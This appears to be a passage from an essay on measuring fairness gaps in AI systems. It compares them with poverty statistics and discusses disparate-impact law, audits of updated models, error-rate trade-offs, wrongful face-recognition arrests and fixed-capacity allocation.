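Changing a school's rules is also quite different from moving a pass mark. Suppose a school suspends 10% of its Black pupils (6% for defiance and 4% for fighting) and 4% of its white pupils (1.5% for defiance and 2.5% for fighting). If it stops suspending pupils for defiance, the ratio of the Black suspension rate to the white rate falls from 2.5 to 1.6. Relaxing a rule can therefore lower the ratio if the school applied that rule especially unequally.

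Scanlan makes a similar complaint about the settlements over subprime mortgages with Countrywide, for $335 million, and Wells Fargo, for $175 million. He says the government faulted both lenders for failing to minimize subprime loans, although reducing such loans would tend to raise the ratio between groups that it monitored. He leaves out an important part of the Countrywide case, in which the Justice Department alleged that the lender had put more than 10,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers into subprime loans while white borrowers with similar credit got prime loans. Comparing similar borrowers avoids much of the problem Scanlan describes, because it does not rely on the raw ratio between groups with different credit scores.

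Rules based on differences can mislead too. Scanlan describes a programme that published report cards on heart surgery. Bypass rates rose from 3.6% to 8.0% among white patients and from 0.9% to 3.0% among Black patients, so the difference grew from 2.7 to 5.0 points while the ratio of white to Black rates fell from 4.0 to 2.7. Observers took the wider difference as a warning that rewarding hospitals for quality would increase racial disparities. Massachusetts then based some hospital payments on a measure of disparity that depended on differences, using kinds of care that over 80% of patients in every group already received. At such high rates, better hospitals tend to have smaller differences and also tend to treat fewer minority patients, so Scanlan thinks the scheme was more likely to move money away from minority patients than towards them.

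### US disparate-impact rules in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact liability. President Trump rejected much of it in Executive Order 14281 in April 2025, and in December the Justice Department withdrew parts of its rules on discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the 1978 guidelines were unconstitutional.

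The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost any hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions based on race to keep their hiring numbers balanced. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. This was close to leveling down, because the city closed a gap in exam results by denying promotion to people who had earned it. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

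According to the opinion, disparate-impact law should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this reading, employers need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. If courts accepted this reading, an employer could probably defend an AI résumé screener by pointing to a plausible link between its scores and the work, without the validation study that the guidelines require.

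Former leaders of the agencies that enforce these laws disagree. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they say the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. They also object that the opinion relies on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in the New Haven case. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends applying the older approach to AI in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the law's basic test for any screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, works as well for software that scores résumés as it did for written exams.

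The opinion does not bind the courts, and it acknowledges that the guidelines were still in effect when it appeared. Later in June, the White House's regulatory office extended the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). But other agencies soon acted on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules, and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

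In July, the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. By October, the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 28 October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat arrest and conviction records.

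Rescinding the guidelines would remove the federal source of the four-fifths rule but leave in place the three-step test, which Congress wrote into law in 1991. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) therefore advises employers to keep checking their results for disparate impact. New York City's law has its own ratio and does not depend on the guidelines either.

### What the EU requires after release

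The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets no numerical limit on gaps between groups. It classes many hiring tools as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life (Article 9(2)), and collect and analyse data on its performance after release (Article 72).

These duties continue through later updates, so they are more useful than a single audit for studying trends. But the provider still has to decide whether to measure a gap as a difference or a ratio, and how much evidence it needs before reporting that an update has narrowed the gap.

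### Comparing an updated model with a frozen one

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, examine how reliable that evidence is. An auditor could compare this year's results with last year's, but the people in the data may have changed as well as the model. Ceross and Zhu instead keep a frozen copy of the original model and run both versions on the same people in each reporting period, using people whom the developer did not use for training or for deciding when to update. They then calculate

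change in disparity = average over periods of (size of the updated model's gap − size of the frozen model's gap).

The gap here is the size of the difference between two groups' true positive rates or false positive rates, regardless of which group's rate is higher. If group A's rate is 5 points higher under one model and group B's is 5 points higher under the other, the formula gives zero.

Comparing an updated model with an unchanged copy of the original over the same period isolates the effect of updating. It does not show whether a group is better off than it was at launch. If both versions become less accurate as the world changes, the updated model can outperform the unchanged one in every period and still serve a group worse than the original did in its first month.

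Ignoring the direction of a gap also introduces an error. Suppose the frozen model has no gap, but by chance half of all audits show group A ahead by 2 points and the other half show group B ahead by 2 points. An auditor who records the direction of each gap gets an average of zero, while one who records only the size gets an average of 2 points.

Now suppose the updated model has a true gap of 5 points in group A's favour. With the same amount of chance variation, half of the audits find a gap of 3 points and half find 7, so the average is still 5. The auditor subtracts 2 from 5 and concludes that the update widened the gap by 3 points, when the true increase was 5.

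Ceross and Zhu give a more realistic version. The frozen model has a rate of 50% in both groups, and the updated model has 50% in one group and 55% in the other. With 500 relevant people in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger, the audit overstates the frozen model's gap by 1.99 points on average and the updated model's by only 0.04 points. A true increase of 5 points therefore appears as 3.05 points on average, and smaller audits are much less accurate.

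| People in the smaller group, per period | People in the larger group, per period | Average estimate of a true 5-point increase |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 0.86 points |
| 100 | 400 | 1.67 points |
| 500 | 2,000 | 3.05 points |

("People" here means only those who count towards the rate. For a true positive rate in lending, they are the applicants who would repay.)

Averaging over more periods reduces the random spread of the estimates, by about two-thirds with ten periods, but their average stays at 3.05, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong number. By the same calculation, an update that removed a 5-point gap would appear to have narrowed it by only 3.05 points.

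Medeiros and Costa's definition of feminization avoids this bias because it keeps the sign of the difference between women's and men's poverty. An AI auditor who did the same would estimate the 5-point change correctly on average. The drawback is that a large gap favouring one group in one period can cancel a large gap favouring another group in the next.

### How often an audit gets the answer wrong

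An auditor normally reports an uncertainty range with an estimate. Ceross and Zhu tested several ways of calculating this range in simulations where they knew the true change in the gap. They classified the gap as narrowed if the whole range was below −0.5 percentage points, widened if it was above 0.5, and little changed or unchanged if it was between these limits. They classified all other results as inconclusive.

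One common method, the *bootstrap*, draws thousands of random samples from the audit's data and recalculates the change each time. A *percentile* interval is the middle 95% of these results. A *basic* interval flips that range around the estimate. If the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3 to 0, the basic interval runs from −4 to −1. Both have the same width, but the auditor would declare that the gap narrowed only with the basic interval, because it excludes zero.

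The table shows 2,000 audits of true positive rates in one simulated setting, with 1,250 people in each of ten reporting periods.

| Type of interval | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive | Wrong, as a fraction of all conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, with smaller resamples | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

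The basic intervals produced almost five times as many correct conclusions as the percentile intervals and 14 times as many wrong ones. Thirteen of the 43 wrong conclusions were false claims that the gap had narrowed. Smaller resamples produced 20 such claims, and in eight of them the gap had widened by more than half a point.

A company that wanted a favorable result could try several respectable methods on the same data and publish the one that showed a smaller gap. Ceross and Zhu recommend that auditors fix the margin before seeing the results, and that they justify their choice of interval.

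Even with the least cautious of these methods, 71% of the audits were inconclusive. Ceross and Zhu warn that an inconclusive audit is not evidence of no problem. These figures come from simple models in a setting they selected for closer study, so the error rates may be quite different elsewhere.

An interval can also miss the true size of a change but still show its direction correctly. In the example where a 5-point increase appears as 3.05, only 12% of the percentile intervals contained the true value, although 95% were supposed to. Yet 58% of the audits correctly found an increase, and none found a reduction.

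### Each group's own change

Ceross and Zhu also advise auditors to report each group's true and false positive rates under both models, because a gap can narrow when results get worse for the better-off group. They used ten years of US Census Bureau data from 29 states to compare how updated and frozen models predicted employment for Black and white people.

| | Every record counts equally | Records weighted to represent the population |
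|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap in false positive rates | −0.69 points | +0.53 points |
| Change in Black people's false positive rate | +0.56 points | +1.06 points |

Whether the updates narrowed or widened the gap depended on the weighting, even though the predictions were the same. Under either weighting, false positives became more common among Black people. An auditor who reported only the first figure in the table could have presented the updates as progress on fairness.

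Developers often update a model because its overall accuracy has fallen. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied how this policy affects models that predict three kinds of complication after surgery. They trained the original models on one year of data from US veterans' hospitals and updated them when performance drifted across the whole patient population. They then compared the original and updated models by race and sex every quarter for ten years. According to Ceross and Zhu's summary, updating could narrow the gaps between groups, widen them or leave them unchanged.

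An average can hide a small group's losses, so a hospital that waits for overall accuracy to fall before updating its model may update too late for that group, or never. Because the results are mixed, a hospital also cannot tell without checking whether an update will increase or reduce fairness.

### Wrongful arrests and missing rates

Some of the most serious harms from AI are known only as counts. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after a face recognition program wrongly matched his driving licence photo to an image from a shop's security video. By January 2025, the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight people wrongfully arrested in the United States after such matches, most of them Black. Reporters have found more cases since.

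Black people's share of these arrests shows who has borne the known harm, which is reason enough for the police to check matches more carefully. But it doesn't measure how much more likely the software is to make a mistake about a Black person because, like women's share of the poor, it depends on how many people from each group are exposed as well as on each group's risk.

Suppose Black people make up 30% of a city's residents and 7 of the 10 people whom its police wrongfully arrest after a match. A Black resident's risk of wrongful arrest is then 5.4 times another resident's. But if 70% of the searches are for Black suspects, the risk per search is the same for both groups. Most of the inequality would come from whom the police search for, and a more accurate program could leave it in place.

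Detroit's police reported 70 facial recognition searches in roughly the first half of 2020, and 68 used a photograph of a Black person. With that imbalance, almost all wrongful arrests would be of Black people even if the program were equally accurate for everyone. NIST's tests give good reason to think that many programs are not equally accurate, but they do not measure how often false matches lead to arrests.

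Counts are equally hard to interpret over time. If searches rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a year and wrongful arrests rise from 2 to 10, each search becomes half as likely to end in a wrongful arrest, but police wrongfully arrest five times as many people. A vendor's report that its product had become safer and a civil rights group's report that it was doing more harm could both be accurate.

The known cases are also a minimum, because a suspect may never learn that police used face recognition, and an innocent person who pleads guilty may never be counted. If people in one group are more likely to find a lawyer or a reporter, even each group's share of the cases will be wrong. Calculating a rate would require police departments to publish the number of searches, matches, arrests and mistaken arrests for each group.

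## Where the comparison with poverty holds and where it fails

The comparison between poverty and AI holds in form. An auditor can apply Medeiros and Costa's definition to the error rates of two versions of a program. In both fields, the gap between two groups can widen while both groups' rates fall. This happened to poverty rates for women and men in much of Latin America, and to error rates for Black and white speakers between Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen3-1.7B.

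The comparison is a poorer guide to what a wider gap means for people, because the two fields differ in several ways.

| | Poverty | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the outcome bad for the person? | Yes | It depends on the prediction and its use |
| Rates for each group | One, for a given poverty line | At least two, one for each kind of error |
| Who chooses the measure? | Usually researchers or statistical agencies | Often the developer |
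| Does the rate measure welfare? | Roughly | Often only indirectly |
| Can every group's rate improve? | Yes | Not selection rates, if the number of places is fixed |
| Who is counted? | Households sampled from a population | Individuals or test items, in whatever data exist |
| Who can change one group's rate? | Governments, with effort | Often the developer, by moving a cutoff |

### Two kinds of error

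A fall in a group's poverty rate is good for that group, but a rise in positive predictions may bring it more loans or more arrests. Even a single program can harm people in two opposite ways. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines software that predicts which students will succeed. A student who was doing fine may face a needless intervention if the software wrongly predicts failure, and a struggling student gets no support if it wrongly predicts success. As in face recognition, moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

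The two error rates also constrain each other, as an identity in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows:

false positive rate = (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × ((1 − *v*) ÷ *v*) × true positive rate,

where *b* is the fraction of the group that has the outcome and *v* is the fraction of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose a program predicts reoffending, and 50% of defendants in group A and 30% in group B would reoffend. If 70% of its positive predictions are correct in both groups, and it catches 70% of reoffenders in both, it must wrongly flag 30% of the people in group A who would not reoffend and 13% of those in group B. A developer can equalize these false positive rates only by letting one of the other two measures differ. Poverty rates have no such constraint, and a government that brings women's poverty down to men's level does not automatically open another gap.

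Combining both errors into overall accuracy does not solve the problem. In an example from *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), a medical program is 85% accurate for each of three groups, but its mistakes are life-threatening misdiagnoses in one group and minor, unnecessary referrals in another.

The comparison with poverty weakens because AI systems can make two kinds of error. This affects differences and ratios between groups most, since which group fares worse can depend on the error an auditor measures. A content-moderation program in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) wrongly flagged safe items most often when their language was unknown, but missed harmful items most often when they were in Vietnamese. Each group's own error rate is still meaningful if the auditor states which error it measures.

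Poverty also has several dimensions, which supports the analogy. Medeiros and Costa describe it as a lack of resources, capabilities or freedoms, and say that feminization can occur in any of these dimensions. A poverty researcher has to choose a dimension and state the choice, and an auditor can do the same with types of error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests comparing missed cases when a screening test leads only to further checks, and false positives when a court decides whom to detain. This answers much of the objection, though a program's two types of error are more tightly linked than the dimensions of poverty usually are.

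### Chosen tests and cutoffs

An error rate also depends on the test. Narla cites a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The result looked equal by the usual measures, but data from audit studies, which typically send employers matched applications, still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

A change in the decision rule can reverse a gap. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tightened a limit on the difference in selection rates between men and women, then tested the models on deliberately corrupted inputs. For a neural network, the true positive rate went from 8.74 percentage points higher for men to 8.70 points higher for women. An auditor who ignored the gap's direction would report almost no change instead of a shift of 17 points.

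Error rates depend on the test, which weakens the comparison with poverty most for levels. A 5% error rate is harder to reach on noisy recordings than on clear ones, so a developer can report a lower rate by choosing an easier test. Differences and ratios between groups are safer if the auditor runs both versions of a program on the same test, although another test might still give a different gap.

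Poverty rates also depend on a chosen line. The European Union's main line is 60% of median income, so if everyone's income doubled, the line would double and nobody would leave poverty. Medeiros and Costa addressed the dependence on a chosen line by repeating their tests with other lines, and an auditor can likewise repeat a comparison with other cutoffs and test sets. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) recommend documenting such choices. Documentation matters more in AI because the company that chooses the test often also sells the product.

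### Fewer errors and better lives

A poverty rate measures how many people lack something they need, while an error rate measures how often a program makes mistakes. Fewer mistakes or more equal decisions do not necessarily leave people better off.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to borrowers after a bank decides whom to lend to. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150:

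expected change in score = 75 × chance of repayment − 150 × chance of default.

A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan profits only from borrowers whose chance is above 80%. If profit is its only goal, the bank will therefore not lower any group's average score, but it will refuse some people whom a loan would have helped.

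Demographic parity can change this. Suppose a bank lends to 60 of 100 applicants in group B but 30 of 100 in group A, and each of those 30 has a 90% chance of repaying. The loans to group A raise its average score by about 16 points. To equalize selection rates, the bank lends to another 30 people in group A, each with a 40% chance of repaying. The 30-percentage-point gap in selection rates closes, but group A's average score now drops by about 2 points instead of rising.

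Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black people in the data when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one, because the bank then lent more cautiously to everyone. Requiring equal true positive rates lowered no group's average score in either case. Equal selection rates are most dangerous when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then loses less by lending too freely to that group than by turning away good customers in the larger one.

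These results depend on assumed gains and losses in credit scores, and the model treats a refusal as harmless. In the model, equal selection rates are also less likely to do harm if the bank has been underestimating the disadvantaged group. A credit score is only a rough measure of welfare, because a family that defaults may still have badly needed the money.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, use a simpler measure, the fraction of each group that receives a positive prediction. They prove that a stricter fairness constraint can lower this fraction for both groups while making the program worse at its task. For example, approval rates might fall from 30% to 25% in group A and from 50% to 40% in group B. Both groups would be worse off, even though the difference between their rates would shrink from 20 points to 15 and the ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.63.

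This can happen because the program studied uses a single boundary to separate approvals from refusals. Tightening the constraint moves the boundary, and people near it can switch sides in either direction. On a standard set of income records, the results for men and women rose and fell irregularly as the constraint tightened, and some versions with a tighter constraint were worse for both sexes than versions with a looser one. However, the constraint limited a mathematical stand-in for the gap in approvals, so tightening it may not have narrowed the gap itself.

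Hu and Chen count every loan approval as a gain, while Liu and colleagues count a loan to someone who will probably default as a loss. Counting approvals seems adequate for something that rarely harms the recipient, such as a vaccination appointment, but Liu and colleagues' approach suits lending better.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that accuracy can even improve because people are doing worse. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who have a 40% chance of repaying, so 40% of the refusals are mistakes. If the applicants' finances deteriorate and their chance of repaying drops to 10%, so does the bank's error rate for them. In the paper's model, the bank's own loans can cause this decline when borrowers default. But delayed effects can also favor fairness. On credit-score data, Valdrighi and colleagues found that a lender that gave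 fairness only a little weight could often have done better by giving it more. Once scores had changed, the fairer policy was at least as good for both the lender and the applicants, and better for one of them.

This weakens the analogy for levels, since a lower error rate need not mean less harm, and differences and ratios between error rates may then misstate the disparity in harm. One remedy is to measure welfare directly. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes a method that assigns a benefit to each combination of decision and outcome. Using Liu and colleagues' numbers, a loan would be worth 75 to someone who repays and −150 to someone who defaults, and a refusal would be worth 0. An auditor could then compare each group's average benefit much as an economist compares incomes. Differences would still be meaningful, but ratios often would not, because an average benefit can be zero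 or negative.

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) goes further by letting a developer set limits, during training, on a program's later effects. Someone still has to measure those effects, and a single table of benefits may not suit everyone. A false alarm may mean a short walk to a clinic for one group and a day's travel for another. In simulations, *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) found that a standard measure of a medical model's usefulness could favour one strategy while the groups' own valuations favoured another. Poverty rates have a milder version of this problem, because the same income can be worth much less to someone who is ill.

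### A fixed number of places

Many programs allocate a limited number of places. If 1,000 people, 500 from each of two groups, apply for 100 places, the groups' selection rates must average 10%, so one rate can rise only if the other falls.

When one group's selection rate rises, the other's falls. This rules out the pattern that makes the feminization of poverty interesting, in which the gap widens while both groups gain. The analogy is therefore weaker for levels, and the choice between differences and ratios is less important, because the two always move together when the rates move in opposite directions.

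When the number of places is fixed, poor information about a group also does that group more harm. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) simulates a program whose risk scores vary more in one group than in the other. Suppose the groups are equally large and equally at risk on average, and their scores follow bell curves with the same mean but a standard deviation of 10 points in group A and 7.5 in group B. If only the people with the top 1% of scores get a place, about 88% of the places go to group A. Group B may have just as many people in great need, but the program cannot identify them.

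Meeting the usual fairness criteria can then greatly reduce the total benefit. In a more extreme example, a hospital has 100 specialist appointments for two groups of 1,000 patients, and 100 patients in each group are ill. The program identifies the ill patients in group A perfectly but does no better than chance in group B, so only one in ten of the appointments given to group B goes to someone who is ill.

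| Rule | Appointments, group A | Appointments, group B | Ill patients seen, group A | Ill patients seen, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See as many ill patients as possible | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Equal selection rates | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Equal true positive rates | 9 | 91 | 9 | 9 |

Equalizing true positive rates closes the gap but reduces the number of ill patients seen from 100 to 18. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that this loss has no upper limit. One of the rules they propose, maximizing the product of the two groups' results, limits the loss and would split the appointments equally here. A better test for group B would do more good than any of these rules.

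Equal selection rates do not guarantee equal benefits either. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) considers two groups that would benefit equally from a programme, but decisions about one group contain more random error. If both groups are selected at the same rate, the people chosen from that group benefit less on average.

The comparison with poverty still holds if we measure true positive rates instead of selection rates. A better program can raise the true positive rate in both groups by giving the same number of appointments to sicker patients. If it went from finding 30% of ill patients in group A and 20% in group B to finding 50% and 25%, both groups would gain, but the gap between them would grow from 10 points to 25.

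### Who the numbers describe

Poverty surveys usually assume that households share their income, which brings women's and men's poverty rates closer together. People do not share predictions in this way, so a program can treat a husband and wife quite differently. This makes it harder to compare the size of a gender gap in poverty with the size of one in AI, whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. A 5-point difference between women and men may be remarkable in poverty data and ordinary in speech recognition. Comparisons of trends are less affected, because each gap can still be compared with its own earlier values.

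Test data are also a poor substitute for a population. The content-moderation audit found a false positive rate 8 percentage points higher for items in an unknown language than for items in English. This gap came from 2 mistakes on 12 safe items in an unknown language and 4 mistakes on 46 in English. One fewer mistake in the smaller group would have eliminated it. Poverty surveys have sampling error too, but they usually cover thousands of households chosen to represent a country.

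Even a large, representative sample can mislead. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that the best possible program will usually perform unequally across groups whose circumstances differ. Suppose a program diagnoses a disease from a blood test. Some results are clear, and the best possible program is wrong about 5% of them. The rest are borderline, and half of those patients have the disease, so every program is wrong about 50% of them. If 40% of group A's results and 10% of group B's are borderline, the best possible error rates are 23% and 9.5%. The gap is 13.5 points, even though the program treats patients with the same result identically.

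Pfohl and colleagues suggest that an auditor also reweight the whole population to match one group's mix of results, then compare its error rates with that group's. In the example the gap disappears, so the mix of results accounts for all of it. On census data from California, such adjustments explained more of the differences between racial groups when a program predicted income than when it predicted who had public health insurance.

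A program with an adjusted gap of zero can still be bad. It could be wrong about 20% of clear results, as long as it was equally inaccurate for similar patients in both groups. The adjustment also does not help patients in group A, who still receive more wrong diagnoses. If group A has more borderline results because doctors see its members too late, that difference may be part of the injustice.

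Bias in who enters the data is harder to correct. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. If the outcome were a disease that half of each group had, the data would show rates of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A program could fit these data perfectly and still badly underestimate the second group's risk, and no one could detect the mistake from the data alone. Levels, differences and ratios would all be wrong.

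Poverty researchers face similar problems, and the analogy partly holds because AI auditors can borrow their methods. Poverty researchers weight surveys to represent the population, and the World Bank study of Latin America compared women and men of the same age, much as Pfohl and colleagues compare similar patients. But AI auditors often lack an equivalent of the census to show who is missing from the data.

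### Control over the result

A developer who knows each person's group can change one group's results in an afternoon by moving that group's cutoff. No government can change men's poverty rate so easily, and few would want to raise it. Leveling down is therefore a real design choice in AI, while in discussions of poverty it is mostly a philosopher's example.

In Valdrighi and colleagues' lending model, a policy that minimizes the worst-off group's burden never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but one that minimizes the gap between the groups' burdens may lower the advantaged group's rate. A developer can often learn what each objective would do before choosing between them.

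Developers' control over a program also makes a gap easier to explain. Medeiros and Costa distinguish the feminization of poverty from the feminization of its causes, meaning an increase in poverty due to gender inequalities. Researchers can detect the first with a survey, but they cannot rerun a decade of Brazilian history with equal pay to measure the second. A developer can run another version of a program on the same people and estimate how much of a gap was avoidable. Differences work better than ratios for this estimate, because the avoidable and unavoidable parts of a difference add up to the whole.

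This failure concerns responsibility more than measurement, so the arithmetic of levels, differences and ratios still applies. But it changes how people should use a trend. Medeiros and Costa write that if poverty is not feminizing, governments can redirect resources to other policies. The lack of a widening trend is a weak reason to ignore a large, stable gap in poverty, and a weaker one in AI, where the developer may be able to narrow the gap with few resources.

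Governments arguably have more control than this contrast suggests, and developers have less. A change to pensions or child benefits can quickly affect one group's poverty rate, and cutting a benefit for couples to match what single mothers receive would be leveling down. Developers often don't know people's race or sex, and Liu and colleagues note that separate cutoffs may face legal challenges. Developers also can't decide how people use a tool, which is partly why stronger students in Sierra Leone may have gained more from the same chatbot.
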